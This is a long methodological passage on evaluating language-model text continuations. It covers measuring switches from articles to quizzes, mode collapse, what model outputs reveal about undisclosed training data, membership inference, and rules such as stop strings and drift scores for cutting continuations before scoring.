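The evaluator first has to find the right base model. Janus compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3, but text-davinci-002 was probably trained from a later model, code-davinci-002. The later comparison initially had the same error, and correcting it weakened one of its results. For open models, the developer's documentation usually names the base model.

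Both models then continue the same article openings, with the template off and the end-of-text token allowed. Temperature and top-p should both be 1, with no top-k limit or repetition penalty. A hundred openings with twenty samples each would give 2,000 continuations per model. The person who marks the switch points should not know which model wrote each text.

The evaluator should first measure how often continuations switch to questions and answers. Because samples from the same opening resemble each other, the evaluator should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole openings, as Cheng and colleagues did with prompts, and keep the base and tuned results for each opening together.

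The second measurement is how much the continuations vary after the switch. Natural switches are hard to use for this because, at a 5% switch rate, twenty samples from one opening yield about one quiz, with no others to compare it with. Quizzes that follow different articles also differ simply because the articles do.

A better method is to give every model the same text up to the switch. The evaluator takes a passage that led to a quiz, cuts it right after "Question:", and draws 100 continuations from each model. The share of continuation pairs with equivalent questions estimates the chance that two outputs coincide, which is the measure Skobelev and colleagues used.

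Suppose 28 of the base model's 100 continuations ask where the river rises, and the other 72 all ask different things. Then 378 of the 4,950 pairs of continuations match, or 7.6%. If 77 of the tuned model's continuations ask that question and the rest all differ, 2,926 pairs match, or 59%. The tuned model has lost variety, regardless of how often it switches to questions and answers. The evaluator should repeat this with several passages, some written by each model, and check that the full quizzes show the same loss of variety as their first questions.

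A person should decide what counts as the same question, or at least check a sample of the decisions, because automatic similarity scores can mislead. Parikh cites a reanalysis of earlier work on convergence in which 20% to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers passed the similarity threshold.

The two measurements give four main outcomes:

| Switch rate in the tuned model | Variety after the switch | What it suggests |
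|---|---|---|
| About the same as the base model | About the same | Tuning had little to do with the quiz. The pretraining data or the end of the article is a more likely cause. |
| Higher | About the same | Tuning made questions more likely without mode collapse. |
| About the same | Lower | Tuning narrowed the quizzes, but did not cause the switch. |
| Higher | Lower | Tuning affected both, and mode collapse may have contributed to the switch. |

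A similar switch rate in the base and tuned models rules out only the tuning stage as the cause. The base model may already have learned the question-and-answer format from instruction data in pretraining.

If the tuned model switches more often and its quizzes are still varied, the form of the new text may help explain why. Summaries, offers of help and replies to an imaginary user would fit a model that treats the article as a request. Lettered exam questions would fit tuning data with many exam items, and the evaluator could search that data if the developer has published it. If checkpoints from each tuning stage are available, testing them all would show at which stage the switch rate rose.

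The last outcome needs another check, because tuning could have made quizzes both more common and more alike without one causing the other. The evaluator can check whether the same quiz follows unrelated articles. Questions about a river's source are unremarkable after an article on a river, but the same photosynthesis question after articles on a river, a painter and a battle would suggest that the model tends to produce it after almost any text.

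Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, described a similar case. Researchers there once overtrained a model to write text with positive sentiment, and its stories then always ended up describing a wedding party. Usually the plot led to the wedding, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about one. The account is second-hand and concerns fiction, but it shows how mode collapse could interrupt a text as well as make it repetitive.

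The tuned model may also switch to questions and answers less often than its base model. This could happen if tuning strengthened the stop signal or sharpened the probabilities in favour of prose. Such a result would be evidence against tuning as the cause of the switch.

A third run with the tuned model's template on is also useful. Its outputs should look like replies from the first line. If the outputs from the supposedly template-free run look the same, the software may be adding the template by default.

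### Why greedy decoding can look like collapse

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Apart from small numerical differences between runs, it therefore gives the same text every time from the same opening, whether or not the model has collapsed.

Greedy decoding also distorts the switch rate. Suppose that at the end of a paragraph, "Question" has a probability of 40%, "The" has 35% and the end-of-text token has 25%. The text switches every time with greedy decoding, but in only 40% of runs with sampling. If the probabilities of "Question" and "The" were swapped, the text would never switch with greedy decoding, but would still switch in 35% of runs with sampling.

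The greedy text is also not necessarily typical of the model. If the most probable token has a 90% chance at each of 200 steps, the chance of sampling that exact text is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. Hewitt and colleagues used greedy decoding to see when following an instruction was the most likely choice at each step. It suits that question, but it can't measure how many other texts the model might write.

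Parikh measured the effect by rerunning his one-word prompts at a requested temperature of 0. At a temperature of 1, WizardLM-2 scored 3.04 bits and was the fifth most unusual model in the panel. At 0 it scored 0.94 bits, the lowest of all. The model's most likely answers were conventional, and nearly all its unusual ones came from sampling.

In the rerun, he reached 105 models through an online service. When he requested a temperature of 0, 47 of them showed no change in variety, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on. The temperature in an evaluator's log may therefore not be the one that produced the text. Running open models locally avoids this problem, and it is also the only practical way to compare most base models with their tuned versions.

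## What the switch can and cannot show about undisclosed training data

Many developers do not publish their training data. When one of their models turns the article on the Arvel into a quiz, it is tempting to conclude that its training data was full of quizzes. The reasoning has a sound basis. Pretraining reduces a model's average prediction error, which has two parts:

average loss = H(data) + KL(data ‖ model)

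H(data) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can reduce. KL(data ‖ model) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the data. It reaches zero when the model generates every kind of text exactly as often as it occurred in training. If 5% of the training documents opened with a question, a perfectly trained base model given only the beginning-of-text token would open 5% of its samples with one.

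*FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to replace training data that developers had not released. The researchers sampled between 58 and 180 million tokens from each of eight models, using only the start token as a prompt, and trained sparse autoencoders on the samples. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The samples were a usable but incomplete substitute. In all five models compared, autoencoders trained from two random starting points agreed on more features when trained on a large public text collection than on the model's own samples. The researchers suspect that the samples were less varied than the public text.

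An evaluator with one quiz has far less to go on, and has to reason backwards from the output to the data.

### What nine models wrote from an empty prompt

To find out which developers had put instruction data into pretraining, a researcher in 2024 gave nine open models only the start token and recorded the most likely text from each. Llama 3 8B wrote a multiple-choice arithmetic question. Llama 2 and Phi-3 each wrote a coding question, which Phi-3 followed with an assistant's reply. Mistral's base model wrote a travel guide to Tulsa, Oklahoma, and Gemma repeated its start token endlessly.

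These models are old now, but three of them provide a test of the method because their developers had disclosed training on instruction data:

| Model | Disclosed training | Most likely text |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1.7 | A late pretraining stage that included Flan | A coding question |
| JetMoE | A late pretraining stage that included instruction data | The start of a program in C |
| OpenHermes | Tuning on instructions, code and mathematics | A guide to making a birdhouse |

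The method detected the instruction data in one of three cases, so a model that doesn't produce a question may still have been trained on many. Even if the three were a random sample of such models, the Wilson interval for the underlying detection rate would be 6% to 79%.

The one success is also doubtful. OLMo 1.7's question reads like a Stack Exchange post, in which a programmer describes a problem and pastes in code, and not like the academic test items in Flan. The model had seen questions in training, as the output suggested, but the output probably came from a part of the data other than Flan.

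The survey also included no model known to have trained without instruction data, so it can't show how often the method raises a false alarm. That matters because the strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

odds after the output = odds before × P(question | much instruction data) / P(question | little instruction data)

Suppose that 60% of models trained on a lot of instruction data produce a question, and that 30% of other models do too. The rate for other models could well be that high, since ordinary web pages contain plenty of questions. If an evaluator then sees a model produce a question, the probability that it was trained on a lot of instruction data rises only from, say, 50% to 67%.

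### Where Llama 3's arithmetic question came from

Llama 3's question defines three variables in sequence, starting with "Let p = 0.2 + -0.3", and asks which of three lettered options is closest to the last variable. The model then answers correctly and ends the text. The researcher considered the question very unlikely to appear in standard web corpora, and took it as a sign of large amounts of instruction and test-like data in pretraining.

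A public dataset contains questions of exactly this type. *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) describes a DeepMind program that generates school mathematics problems. One of its modules produces questions about which number in a list is closest to a given number. The program can make a problem longer by defining its numbers through earlier steps, each beginning with "Let". It generated 2 million training questions for each module.

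The dataset is also part of *The Pile* (2021), an 825-gibibyte collection of training text from 22 sources, where it is called DM Mathematics. The documents there contain long runs of "closest to" and "nearest to" questions with the same lettered options and the same odd use of adding a negative number where a person would subtract. Llama 3's question therefore almost certainly comes from DeepMind's program. The researcher was right that a web crawl would rarely contain such text, but anyone who trained on this well-known public collection would have included it without adding any instruction data.

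The layout differs, however. In the Pile, the answer follows on the next line, with no "Question:" or "Answer:" label, and a document of up to about 8,000 characters can hold dozens of problems. Llama 3 wrote both labels and produced the end-of-text token after one answer. Someone probably reformatted the problems into short documents with one labelled question each. A developer preparing question-and-answer data might do that, so the researcher's conclusion could still be partly correct. But Saxton and colleagues also print their examples with these labels, so the labels alone do not show why the problems were reformatted.

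The match supports only the claim that Llama 3 was trained on problems from this program or on close imitations of them. Meta has not disclosed whether this text came from the Pile, DeepMind's own files, a new run of the program or another model's output.

### The most likely text and the typical text

Samples from the next version of the model show how misleading the most likely text can be. The first 100 samples in *true synthetic llama3.1 8b*, a Hugging Face dataset, are all labelled arithmetic questions about the nearest number, and differ only in their letters, signs and a few decimals. The publisher doesn't state the prompt, but records a temperature of 0.2 and a top-p of 0.5.

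When Cho and colleagues sampled Llama 3.1 8B from its start token, the texts opened with about 13,200 different tokens, or 10% of its vocabulary. The model can therefore write more than one kind of opening, which is a reason to doubt that it trained mostly on arithmetic. The count doesn't measure how many of the texts were questions.

Rigid formats have an advantage when decoding settings make likely tokens even likelier. Suppose "Question" opens 4% of the training documents and "The" opens 3%, while thousands of other tokens share the remaining 93%, none with more than 1%. Greedy decoding would open every text with "Question". A temperature of 0.2 would raise the probability of "Question" to at least 75%, and a top-p of 0.5 would then remove every alternative. Either way, every sample would begin with "Question", although only 4% of the documents do. The fixed wording of the problems would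 then leave few likely alternatives for the tokens that follow.

To estimate proportions, the evaluator needs many samples at a temperature of 1 with no top-p or top-k limit. The 2024 researcher suggested sampling at increasingly high temperatures to see more of the training data. Temperatures above 1 would reveal rarer kinds of text, but they would also produce those kinds more often than the model's learned probabilities imply, so the counts could not be used to estimate their share.

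Even with correct sampling settings, the samples depend on the model. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, but the first tokens of Cho and colleagues' samples covered 5.4% of the vocabulary for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, 3.1% for the 2.8-billion and 13.4% for the 6.9-billion, which produced the fewest tokens overall. One possible reason is that Pythia's data had no marker between documents, so these models never learned what usually follows a start token. An empty prompt is a poor way to sample the training data of a model that hasn't learned this.

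### What an article opening selects

An encyclopedia article that turns into a quiz provides even less information about the whole training set. The model predicts what follows text like the article's opening, so its continuation depends mostly on the small part of the training data that resembles an article.

Two invented training sets, each with a billion documents, show how far the switch rate can be from the overall share of questions:

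| | Articles followed by questions | Articles without questions | Exam questions in separate documents | Expected switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 800,000 | 9.2 million | None | 8% |
| Set B | None | 10 million | 300 million | About 0% |

A model trained on Set A would switch often, even though fewer than one document in a thousand has questions attached. A model trained on Set B would hardly ever switch, even though nearly a third of its documents are exam questions. These rates assume the model learned the frequencies perfectly and the software let it stop. In practice, Set B might also cause some switches, because a model can combine formats it learned separately.

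An evaluator who knew what fraction of the training set resembled encyclopedia articles could multiply it by the switch rate to estimate how much of the whole set consists of articles with questions attached. For Set A, that is 1% × 8%, or 0.08%. But developers of closed models do not usually publish the fraction of encyclopedic text either.

The Olmo 3 experiments with chat markers showed that a small amount of formatted text can have a large effect on the output if it comes near the end of training. A high switch rate may therefore reflect a short midtraining stage more than the trillions of tokens before it.

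Tuning also changes the output. The 2024 survey included three models from the Mistral family. The base model wrote about Tulsa, the instruction-tuned one wrote an arithmetic problem of DeepMind's type, and OpenHermes, which other developers had tuned from a Mistral model, wrote about a birdhouse. The arithmetic may have come from the tuning data, or tuning may have made the model more likely to produce something the base model had already learned, so the instruction-tuned model's output alone is not clear evidence of what was in Mistral's pretraining data. Kwon and Zou's guess that exam material in training explains Qwen's exam questions has the same weakness, because all the Qwen models they tested had further training after pretraining.

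### Completing text that was not in the training data

A word-for-word match with an existing document is stronger evidence of what a model was trained on than a shared format is, because a model is very unlikely to produce a long, unpredictable passage by chance. But such a match does not prove that the model trained on the passage, as Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

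Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

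The researchers looked up a random sample of the surviving passages and found a near-duplicate of each in the data, which had escaped deletion because of small differences. They repeated the experiment with a much stricter filter that removed any text sharing five or more consecutive tokens with a passage. About 1% of the passages still survived, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The 40% applies only to passages that a model had already memorised, so it is not the chance that a model can complete any unseen text.

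The researchers also showed that someone could deliberately hide a text from such a search. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and damaged up to 2,000 copies of each, for example by replacing half the tokens at random. After being fine-tuned on the damaged copies, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original. Cutting the text into short pieces worked much less well.

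If a quiz contains a long passage from a published exam, the model very probably trained on that passage or something close to it. The match doesn't show which website or dataset supplied the text.

Short arithmetic problems need more caution, because the same one can be generated twice by chance. In DeepMind's program, the simplest training questions can typically have a probability of being generated as high as 1 in 1,000. Saxton and colleagues calculated that up to 2% of the test questions could also be among the 2 million training questions, even though each test question has a probability of at most 1 in 100 million. Finding Llama 3's exact problem in the public files would therefore add little to the evidence from its template.

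### Testing whether a particular text was in the training data

Membership inference is a more systematic way to try to determine whether a model trained on a text, using the probabilities the model assigns to it. *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 such methods on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public.

For each type of data, they collected texts from the models' training data and similar texts from outside it. They matched the two groups for length and vocabulary and, where possible, for quality and date. To check that the second group was new to the models, they searched the full training data for every 13-token sequence in each of its texts, and rejected a text if 20% or more of its sequences appeared there.

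They scored each method by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The best methods averaged only 0.68. If the scores for both groups followed normal curves of equal width, a method with this AUC would find about 16% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the new ones.

The results depended heavily on the type of text. The eight best methods averaged 0.86 on purpose-built mathematics datasets and 0.59 on everything else. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the five best methods averaged 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 0.99 for the 32-billion-parameter one. The number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference, since some web pages appeared more often than the mathematics problems but were harder to detect.

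Membership inference may thus be useful when a continuation contains a standard mathematics problem, but its value for an encyclopedia article or a reading-comprehension quiz remains unclear. Shi and colleagues left out Wikipedia because they could not find comparable new articles, and Flan because they could not match text lengths.

Poorly matched comparisons can also give false results. When the researchers stopped matching the two groups for quality, date and vocabulary, the AUC of one method changed by 0.42 on one type of data. On web pages about mathematics, removing the matching raised one method's score by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. The scores evidently reflected differences in style as well as training.

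Testing whether a quiz was in the training data is also unreliable when the model wrote the quiz. Most of the better methods treat a high probability as a sign of training, but sampling already favours text to which the model gives a high probability, so the quiz may get a high probability simply because the model generated it. A fairer test would use the published exam that the quiz seems to come from, along with comparable exams written after the model was trained.

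### Ranking the evidence

The evidence about an undisclosed training set falls into four levels, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Format alone, such as "Question:" after an article | The model learned this format at some stage | Textbooks and study guides, tuning, or software that prevented the article from ending |
| A distinctive template, such as DeepMind's arithmetic problems | The training data included this dataset or imitations of it | A reformatted copy, or text by another model that had learned the template |
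| A long, unpredictable passage that matches a published text | The training data included the passage or a close copy | Quotations and near-duplicates on other pages |
| A search of the model's own open training data | The data contains the text, in a known place and number of copies | Nothing, as far as its presence is concerned; the cause of the switch still needs an experiment |

The quiz about the Arvel belongs on the lowest level because its labels are common and any geography teacher might write "Where does the river rise?" To look for stronger evidence, an evaluator could collect a few dozen quizzes from the base model and check for features that ordinary worksheets do not share, such as an unusual heading or a fixed order of question types. If those features match a public dataset, the evaluator could then search that dataset for long passages from the quizzes.

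An evaluator cannot reach the highest level for a closed model. Searching a public collection such as *The Pile* can show that a text was available to the developer, but not that the developer used it. With Olmo 3, however, an evaluator can search the actual training data.

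## Where to cut the continuation before scoring it

Where to cut depends on what the evaluator is scoring. To score the factual accuracy or style of encyclopedia articles, the evaluator should cut everything after the switch point, because that text belongs to a different task. The text should stay if the evaluator is measuring the model's own behaviour, such as how often it turns articles into quizzes, because the switch is then the result.

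Kwon and Zou removed repetitive passages from the outputs before labelling the subject of each text, because those passages carried little meaning. They then studied the removed passages separately to see how the model families differed.

A quiz left in the text can raise or lower the accuracy score even though the article itself hasn't changed. Suppose an article makes 20 factual statements, of which 15 are true, for a score of 75%. Five multiple-choice questions follow, with four options each. If the fact-checking software treats every option as a claim, it counts 20 more statements, only 5 of them true, and the score drops to 50%. If the quiz instead repeats five of the true facts as answers, the score rises to 80%.

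### Cutting a saved copy

An evaluator should save the raw output and cut only a copy, as the DROP benchmark shows. DROP asks questions about a paragraph of text, and many of the answers are numbers. In 2023 the software that ran it for a public ranking of models ended each output at the first full stop. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* reports that an answer of 12.25 stopped at 12, while a model that had correctly answered with a whole number kept writing until it happened to produce a full stop. Most models scored below 10 out of 100.

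One of those run-on answers reverses the river example, going from an answer to a passage. According to the discussion page *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), Mistral 7B correctly answered "10", left a blank line, and began a new passage about a basketball team's 2006–07 season. The prompt contained worked examples, so the model followed its answer with a passage for the next question.

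Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead, and the new scores agreed well with the models' results on other benchmarks. But changing the cut could not restore the digits after a decimal point, because the models had never generated them. Fixing this properly would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so the company withdrew the benchmark.

The logged reason each output ended is useful here too. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a paper on training small models to imitate larger ones, stored only the text of its outputs and later had to infer which ones had hit the length limit. Its evaluation software now records the stop reason and token count for every output.

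### Accepting the end-of-text token

The simplest rule is to score everything up to the model's end-of-text token. This works when the model produces the token right after the article and the software has not blocked it. It fails when the training documents contain both an article and questions about it, as in Nemotron-CC. A model that has learned this pattern well will write the article, then the questions, and only then the token.

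A model may also stop too soon, as base models did with some of the coding prompts that Cheng and colleagues used. An evaluator who supplies a whole opening paragraph could therefore get some empty continuations, and should decide beforehand whether to count them as failures or exclude them from the score. Excluding them will inflate the average accuracy of a model that stops whenever it has little to write about.

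### Stopping when the end-of-text token becomes likely

A stricter version ends the text as soon as the end-of-text token is among the model's few most likely next tokens, even if sampling would have picked a different one. Spataru and colleagues tested this in 2024 on the 500 Llama 2 70B biographies described earlier. Each biography could run to 500 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Before checking the facts, they deleted unfinished sentences, because the fact-extraction software tended to produce facts that those sentences didn't state.

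| Where the text ends | Facts per biography | Share of facts that are correct | Share of the original correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum length | 43.9 | 44.6% | 100% |
| End-of-text token in the top 5 | 14.5 | 58.0% | 42.7% |
| End-of-text token in the top 10 | 5.4 | 70.3% | 18.9% |
| Ideal point | 10.0 | 81.7% | 41.8% |

The ideal point is the cut that best separates true facts from false ones, so finding it requires already knowing which facts are true. Even this cut removed 58% of the true facts along with 92% of the false ones. Errors started early in these texts, and in 37% of the biographies the ideal point fell within the first tenth of the facts.

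The top-10 rule looks good on accuracy alone, but it leaves about five facts per biography, and none in 13 of the 500 texts. A model that writes one safe sentence about each person would also score well, so an accuracy score means little without the length of the text.

A different rule produced more accurate text at about the same length. For each biography, Spataru and colleagues generated three more versions and measured how closely each sentence matched them. They ended the text where the mismatch had grown by more than half since the first sentence. This left 13.4 facts per biography, 67.6% of them correct, compared with 58.0% for the top-5 rule, but it took about ten times as much computation.

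The benefit was less clear for encyclopedia articles in general. On 5,000 Wikipedia topics, the top-5 rule shortened the average text from 223 tokens to 60. A score based on questions about the text rose from 30.9 to 36.6, but two scores that compared extracted statements with the real article fell, from 19.5 to 12.7 and from 10.6 to 6.1.

These results all concern factual drift. The study did not count changes of format, but it did come across one. In a separate experiment, the researchers added examples to the prompt that showed the model how to send questions to another system while writing. After finishing a biography, the model sometimes started a paragraph explaining how to send such questions. The format came from the prompt, so this is weak evidence about articles that switch format without such examples.

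The top-5 rule would probably prevent many quizzes but also end many articles too early. In the river example, the end-of-text token was the second most likely token after the sentence about salmon, with a probability of 30%. The rule would end the article there every time, although the model would otherwise write another sentence in 62% of cases.

### Newer stopping rules

Later work has tried to limit how often a text ends too soon. In *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) compare the probability a model gives each token with the probability a deliberately weakened version of the model gives it. Their method adds up the differences and ends the text when the total passes a statistical threshold. The user chooses how often a premature stop is acceptable.

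With the limit set at 10%, the method stopped too early in 8.3% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It used 84 tokens on average, compared with 150 for a fixed length. The guarantee doesn't cover whether answers are correct, and between 13% and 23% of the outputs that passed the threshold had wrong answers. An extra check at the end of each sentence reduced that to 11%.

This method is hard to transfer to the river article. Shihab and colleagues let the model finish, note its final answer, and treat an earlier stop as premature if the answer at that point was different or the sentence was incomplete. An encyclopedia article has no final answer, so someone would first have to define when it contains enough information for the reader.

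The gain from better stopping also varies between tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calculated the effect of cutting every correct output at the first point where the software could have extracted the right answer. This would have improved the median model's efficiency by about 30% on CogniLoad, a reasoning benchmark, but by less than half a percent on three other benchmarks, including GSM8K.

### Stop strings in an evaluation harness

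A stop string is a sequence of characters, such as "Question:", at which the software ends the output. Many evaluators set them through the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software from the research group EleutherAI that runs models on standard benchmarks. EleutherAI's *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) is the version released in May. In EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, a guide for new users, the example settings for a GSM8K task are:

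| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `doc_to_text` | "Question:", the problem, a line break, "Answer:" | Builds the prompt |
| `output_type` | `generate_until` | Lets the model write until it reaches a stop string |
| `until` | `["\n\n"]` | Ends the output at the first blank line |
| `do_sample` | `false` | Turns on greedy decoding |
| `metric` | `exact_match` | Requires the answer to match the reference |

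Cutting the output at a blank line suits prompts that contain worked examples. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* explains that the evaluation harness separates these examples with a blank line by default, so a blank line in the output is where the model would start another problem. The same setting would cut off an encyclopedia article after its first paragraph.

An older version of the GSM8K task used three stop strings: ":", "Question:" and "Question". The colon cut some answers short. In *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, ArkaAbacus showed an output by Llama-3-70B-Instruct that broke off after a few words, just before the first step of its solution. Removing the colon from the list raised that model's score from 85.8% to 90.9%, and raised the score of Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a model tuned from Llama 3, from 67.8% to 88.9%.

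Hugging Face, whose public ranking used the old list, replied that it had frozen the settings so that every model was tested under the same conditions, and that the overall ranking should therefore be fair. But the same rule lowered one model's score by 5 points and the other's by 21. The gap between them was 18 points with the colon and 2 points without it. A fair comparison requires applying one rule to every model, but the evaluator also has to check whether the rule lowers some models' scores more than others.

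Stop strings can also fail for technical reasons. The harness reads its settings from a YAML file, where a line break, written `\n`, must be in double quotation marks. In single quotation marks, according to EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting*, the software looks for a backslash followed by the letter n, which hardly ever occurs in an article, so the intended stop never happens. EleutherAI's *Releases* notes the opposite error, a bug in version 0.4.0 that sometimes cut outputs too early.

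#### Stop strings on encyclopedia articles

For articles, an evaluator might choose "Question:", "Q:" and "User:". Here is how these three would handle some invented passages:

| Passage in the continuation | What it is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Question: Where does the river rise?" | Quiz | Correct cut |
| "1. Where does the river rise? (a) Mount Tarn" | Exam item | Missed |
| "Review questions", then a numbered list | Worksheet | Missed |
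| "Can you make this shorter?" as a new paragraph | Dialogue without labels | Missed |
| An interview with a fisherman, quoted with "Q:" and "A:" | Part of the article | Wrong cut |
| "FAQ: fishing permits", the title of a cited leaflet | Part of the article | Wrong cut |

In the last row, "Q:" matches because it is part of "FAQ:". Requiring each string to start a line would fix that row, but the search would then miss the river example, where "Question:" follows the sentence about salmon in the same paragraph. It also wouldn't help with the interview, since interviews usually put each question on its own line.

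A longer list of stop strings catches more quizzes but also cuts more articles short. The word "Question" alone, as in the old GSM8K list, would cut an article on British television at the first mention of the programme *Question Time*. Stop strings are still useful for quickly finding possible places to cut. If the evaluator applies them to saved text, a person can check each match before any text is removed.

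Some evaluators combine several rules. *PAIR* (2026), a paper on faster processing of long texts, required the model to write "Final Answer:" before its answer. After that marker, the software ended the output when it detected rambling or at least 24 words had followed. It also ended the output at signs of leaked chat text, and the overall limit was 200 tokens. If the marker never appeared, the software scored the first line. The paper used the same procedure for all the models it compared. An article has no such marker, but a rule for cutting one should also specify what happens when it finds nothing to cut.

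### A fixed length

Cutting every continuation at the same length is easy and needs no judgement about format. It also makes texts comparable. Accuracy tends to fall as a text gets longer, as Zhao and colleagues found with biographies written by GPT-4o, so a model that writes 100 words would otherwise have an advantage over one that writes 500.

A fixed length is an arbitrary way to remove quizzes, though. The river article has 45 words of prose before "Question:", so a cut at 100 words would leave more quiz than article. Another model might write 600 words of good prose about the Arvel, and the same cut would remove 500 of them.

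Choosing a length for each item can work better when the evaluator knows how long the answer should be. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) tested models that fill a gap in a computer program. A correct completion scored zero if extra text followed it, so the paper also reported scores for only the first few lines of each output. This cut raised the scores of two base models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 7B, by 6.3 and 6.0 points. After fine-tuning on examples that ended exactly where the gap ended, the models had learned to stop by themselves, and the gains from cutting shrank to 0.7 and 0.4 points.

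If an evaluator scores continuations without cutting them, part of the difference between a base model and a tuned one may come from the base model's run-on text. Cutting limits the comparison to what each model wrote before the cut, but it no longer gives the tuned model credit for stopping. Both comparisons are legitimate, so readers need to know which one produced the score.

### Checking the format of each paragraph

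The remaining option is to label each paragraph as prose or question-and-answer and cut where the format changes. A person can do this for a few hundred continuations. For more, the evaluator needs a classifier, which could be a language model with written instructions.

In code generation, a system called CodeFast already uses a small trained model to predict when the rest of an output will be superfluous. It made generation 34% to 452% faster while preserving the quality of the code. But Solovyeva and Castor (2026), in *Babbling Suppression*, point out that such a detector needs retraining for each new model, task and programming language. A detector trained on quizzes from one model might likewise miss those from another.

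If the software cuts at the first paragraph flagged as a question, even an accurate classifier can make it cut an article that never switches. If the classifier mislabels 2% of prose paragraphs as questions, a 20-paragraph article with no switch has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. The cut should therefore be based on the whole sequence of labels, and the drift score of Spataru and colleagues is one way to do that.

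#### The drift score

For a text with N facts, let sᵢ be 1 if fact i is correct and 0 if it is not. The score is

max over k of ½ × [(s₁ + … + sₖ) / k + ((1 − sₖ₊₁) + … + (1 − s_N)) / (N − k)]

This is the average described earlier, taken at the split position k that makes it highest. Another parameter, m, sets the minimum number of facts on each side of the split, so that a single fact at the beginning or end cannot determine the result.

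The following adaptation to format drift is not in the original paper. The best place to cut the continuation is after the last prose paragraph before it switches to questions and answers.

Take an invented continuation of ten paragraphs. The last four are questions and answers, and there is one stray question in paragraph 3:

| Paragraph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
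| Label | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the cut comes after paragraph 6, five of the six paragraphs before it are prose and all four after it are questions, so the score is ½ × (5/6 + 4/4), or 0.92. A cut after paragraph 2, just before the stray question, scores ½ × (2/2 + 5/8), or 0.81. A cut after paragraph 7 scores 0.86. The best cut is therefore after paragraph 6. Cutting at the first question would discard three of the five prose paragraphs.

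The cut leaves the stray question in the text. The question belongs to the article if it is a quotation, but if it is a quiz item, the evaluator can exclude it from the accuracy score as long as the same rule applies to every model.

#### When not to cut

The formula always returns a number, even if the article never switches. Ten paragraphs of prose score 0.5 at every split, and so do ten paragraphs of questions. The evaluator therefore needs a minimum score for cutting the text. With a minimum of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, a single mislabelled paragraph in an otherwise continuous article would cause a cut only if it came last. In the earlier example with 20 paragraphs, this threshold lowers the risk of a wrong cut from 33% to about 2%.

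Some texts have no single switch point. If prose and questions alternate through all ten paragraphs, the score is 0.78. If four paragraphs of prose are followed by three of questions and three more of prose, it is 0.75. Both scores stay below the threshold, as they should, because a single cut would misrepresent either text. A person should read these texts and decide. A continuation with questions in all ten paragraphs also needs separate treatment, because it has no article to score.

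Short texts can get high scores by chance. To check for this, Spataru and colleagues shuffled each text's labels 1,000 times and counted how often the score was at least as high as the original order's score. For the ten-paragraph example, the probability can be calculated exactly. Five prose labels and five question labels have 252 possible orders, and 11 of them score 0.92 or more, so a random order has a 4.4% chance of scoring that high. This fairly clear switch is therefore only just distinguishable from a random mixture. A continuation of three or four paragraphs is too short for the score to be informative, and reading it takes less time than scoring it.

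Paragraphs are also too coarse a unit when the switch happens in the middle of one. In the river example, the prose and the first question share a paragraph, so cutting at a paragraph boundary would either remove three good sentences or leave a question in. The evaluator can use the score to find the right paragraph, but then has to find the exact character where the switch happens.

### Repetition and run-on code

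Repetition needs a separate rule. Kwon and Zou removed everything from the first occurrence of the repeated phrase onward when a text met their definition of a loop. This loses very little, because in more than 96% of cases the repetition continued until the token limit.

The rule is mechanical, so two evaluators will always make the same cut. That is its main advantage over a format check, where people may disagree about whether a heading belongs to the article or the worksheet. But the rule finds only exact repetition, so it doesn't cut a quiz with ten different questions. The result also depends on the length of the output, because the repeated part must fill at least 5% of the text. A 15-character phrase that occurs five times counts as repetitive in a text of 1,500 characters, but not in a text of 2,000.

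Cutting everything after a quiz begins would need similar support. The cut is as safe as Kwon and Zou's if articles almost never resume after the questions, but it discards real prose if they resume in, say, a fifth of cases. Nobody appears to have measured how often encyclopedia articles resume after a quiz.

Code generation allows a much firmer rule, because software can test whether a program works. Solovyeva and Castor tested ten models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on programming problems in Python and Java. The models often kept going after a correct solution, adding explanations, further tests, alternative versions or nonsense. In Python, CodeLlama-7B often produced close to the limit of 1,000 tokens, although its correct solutions usually ended within the first 200. It did not do this in Java. Phi4-4B ran on in Java but not in Python, so a model that stops cleanly on one kind of text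 may not do so on another.

Their method checks the output while the model is writing:

1. It waits until the text contains what looks like a complete function.
2. It checks the function's syntax and, where the language requires it, the data types.
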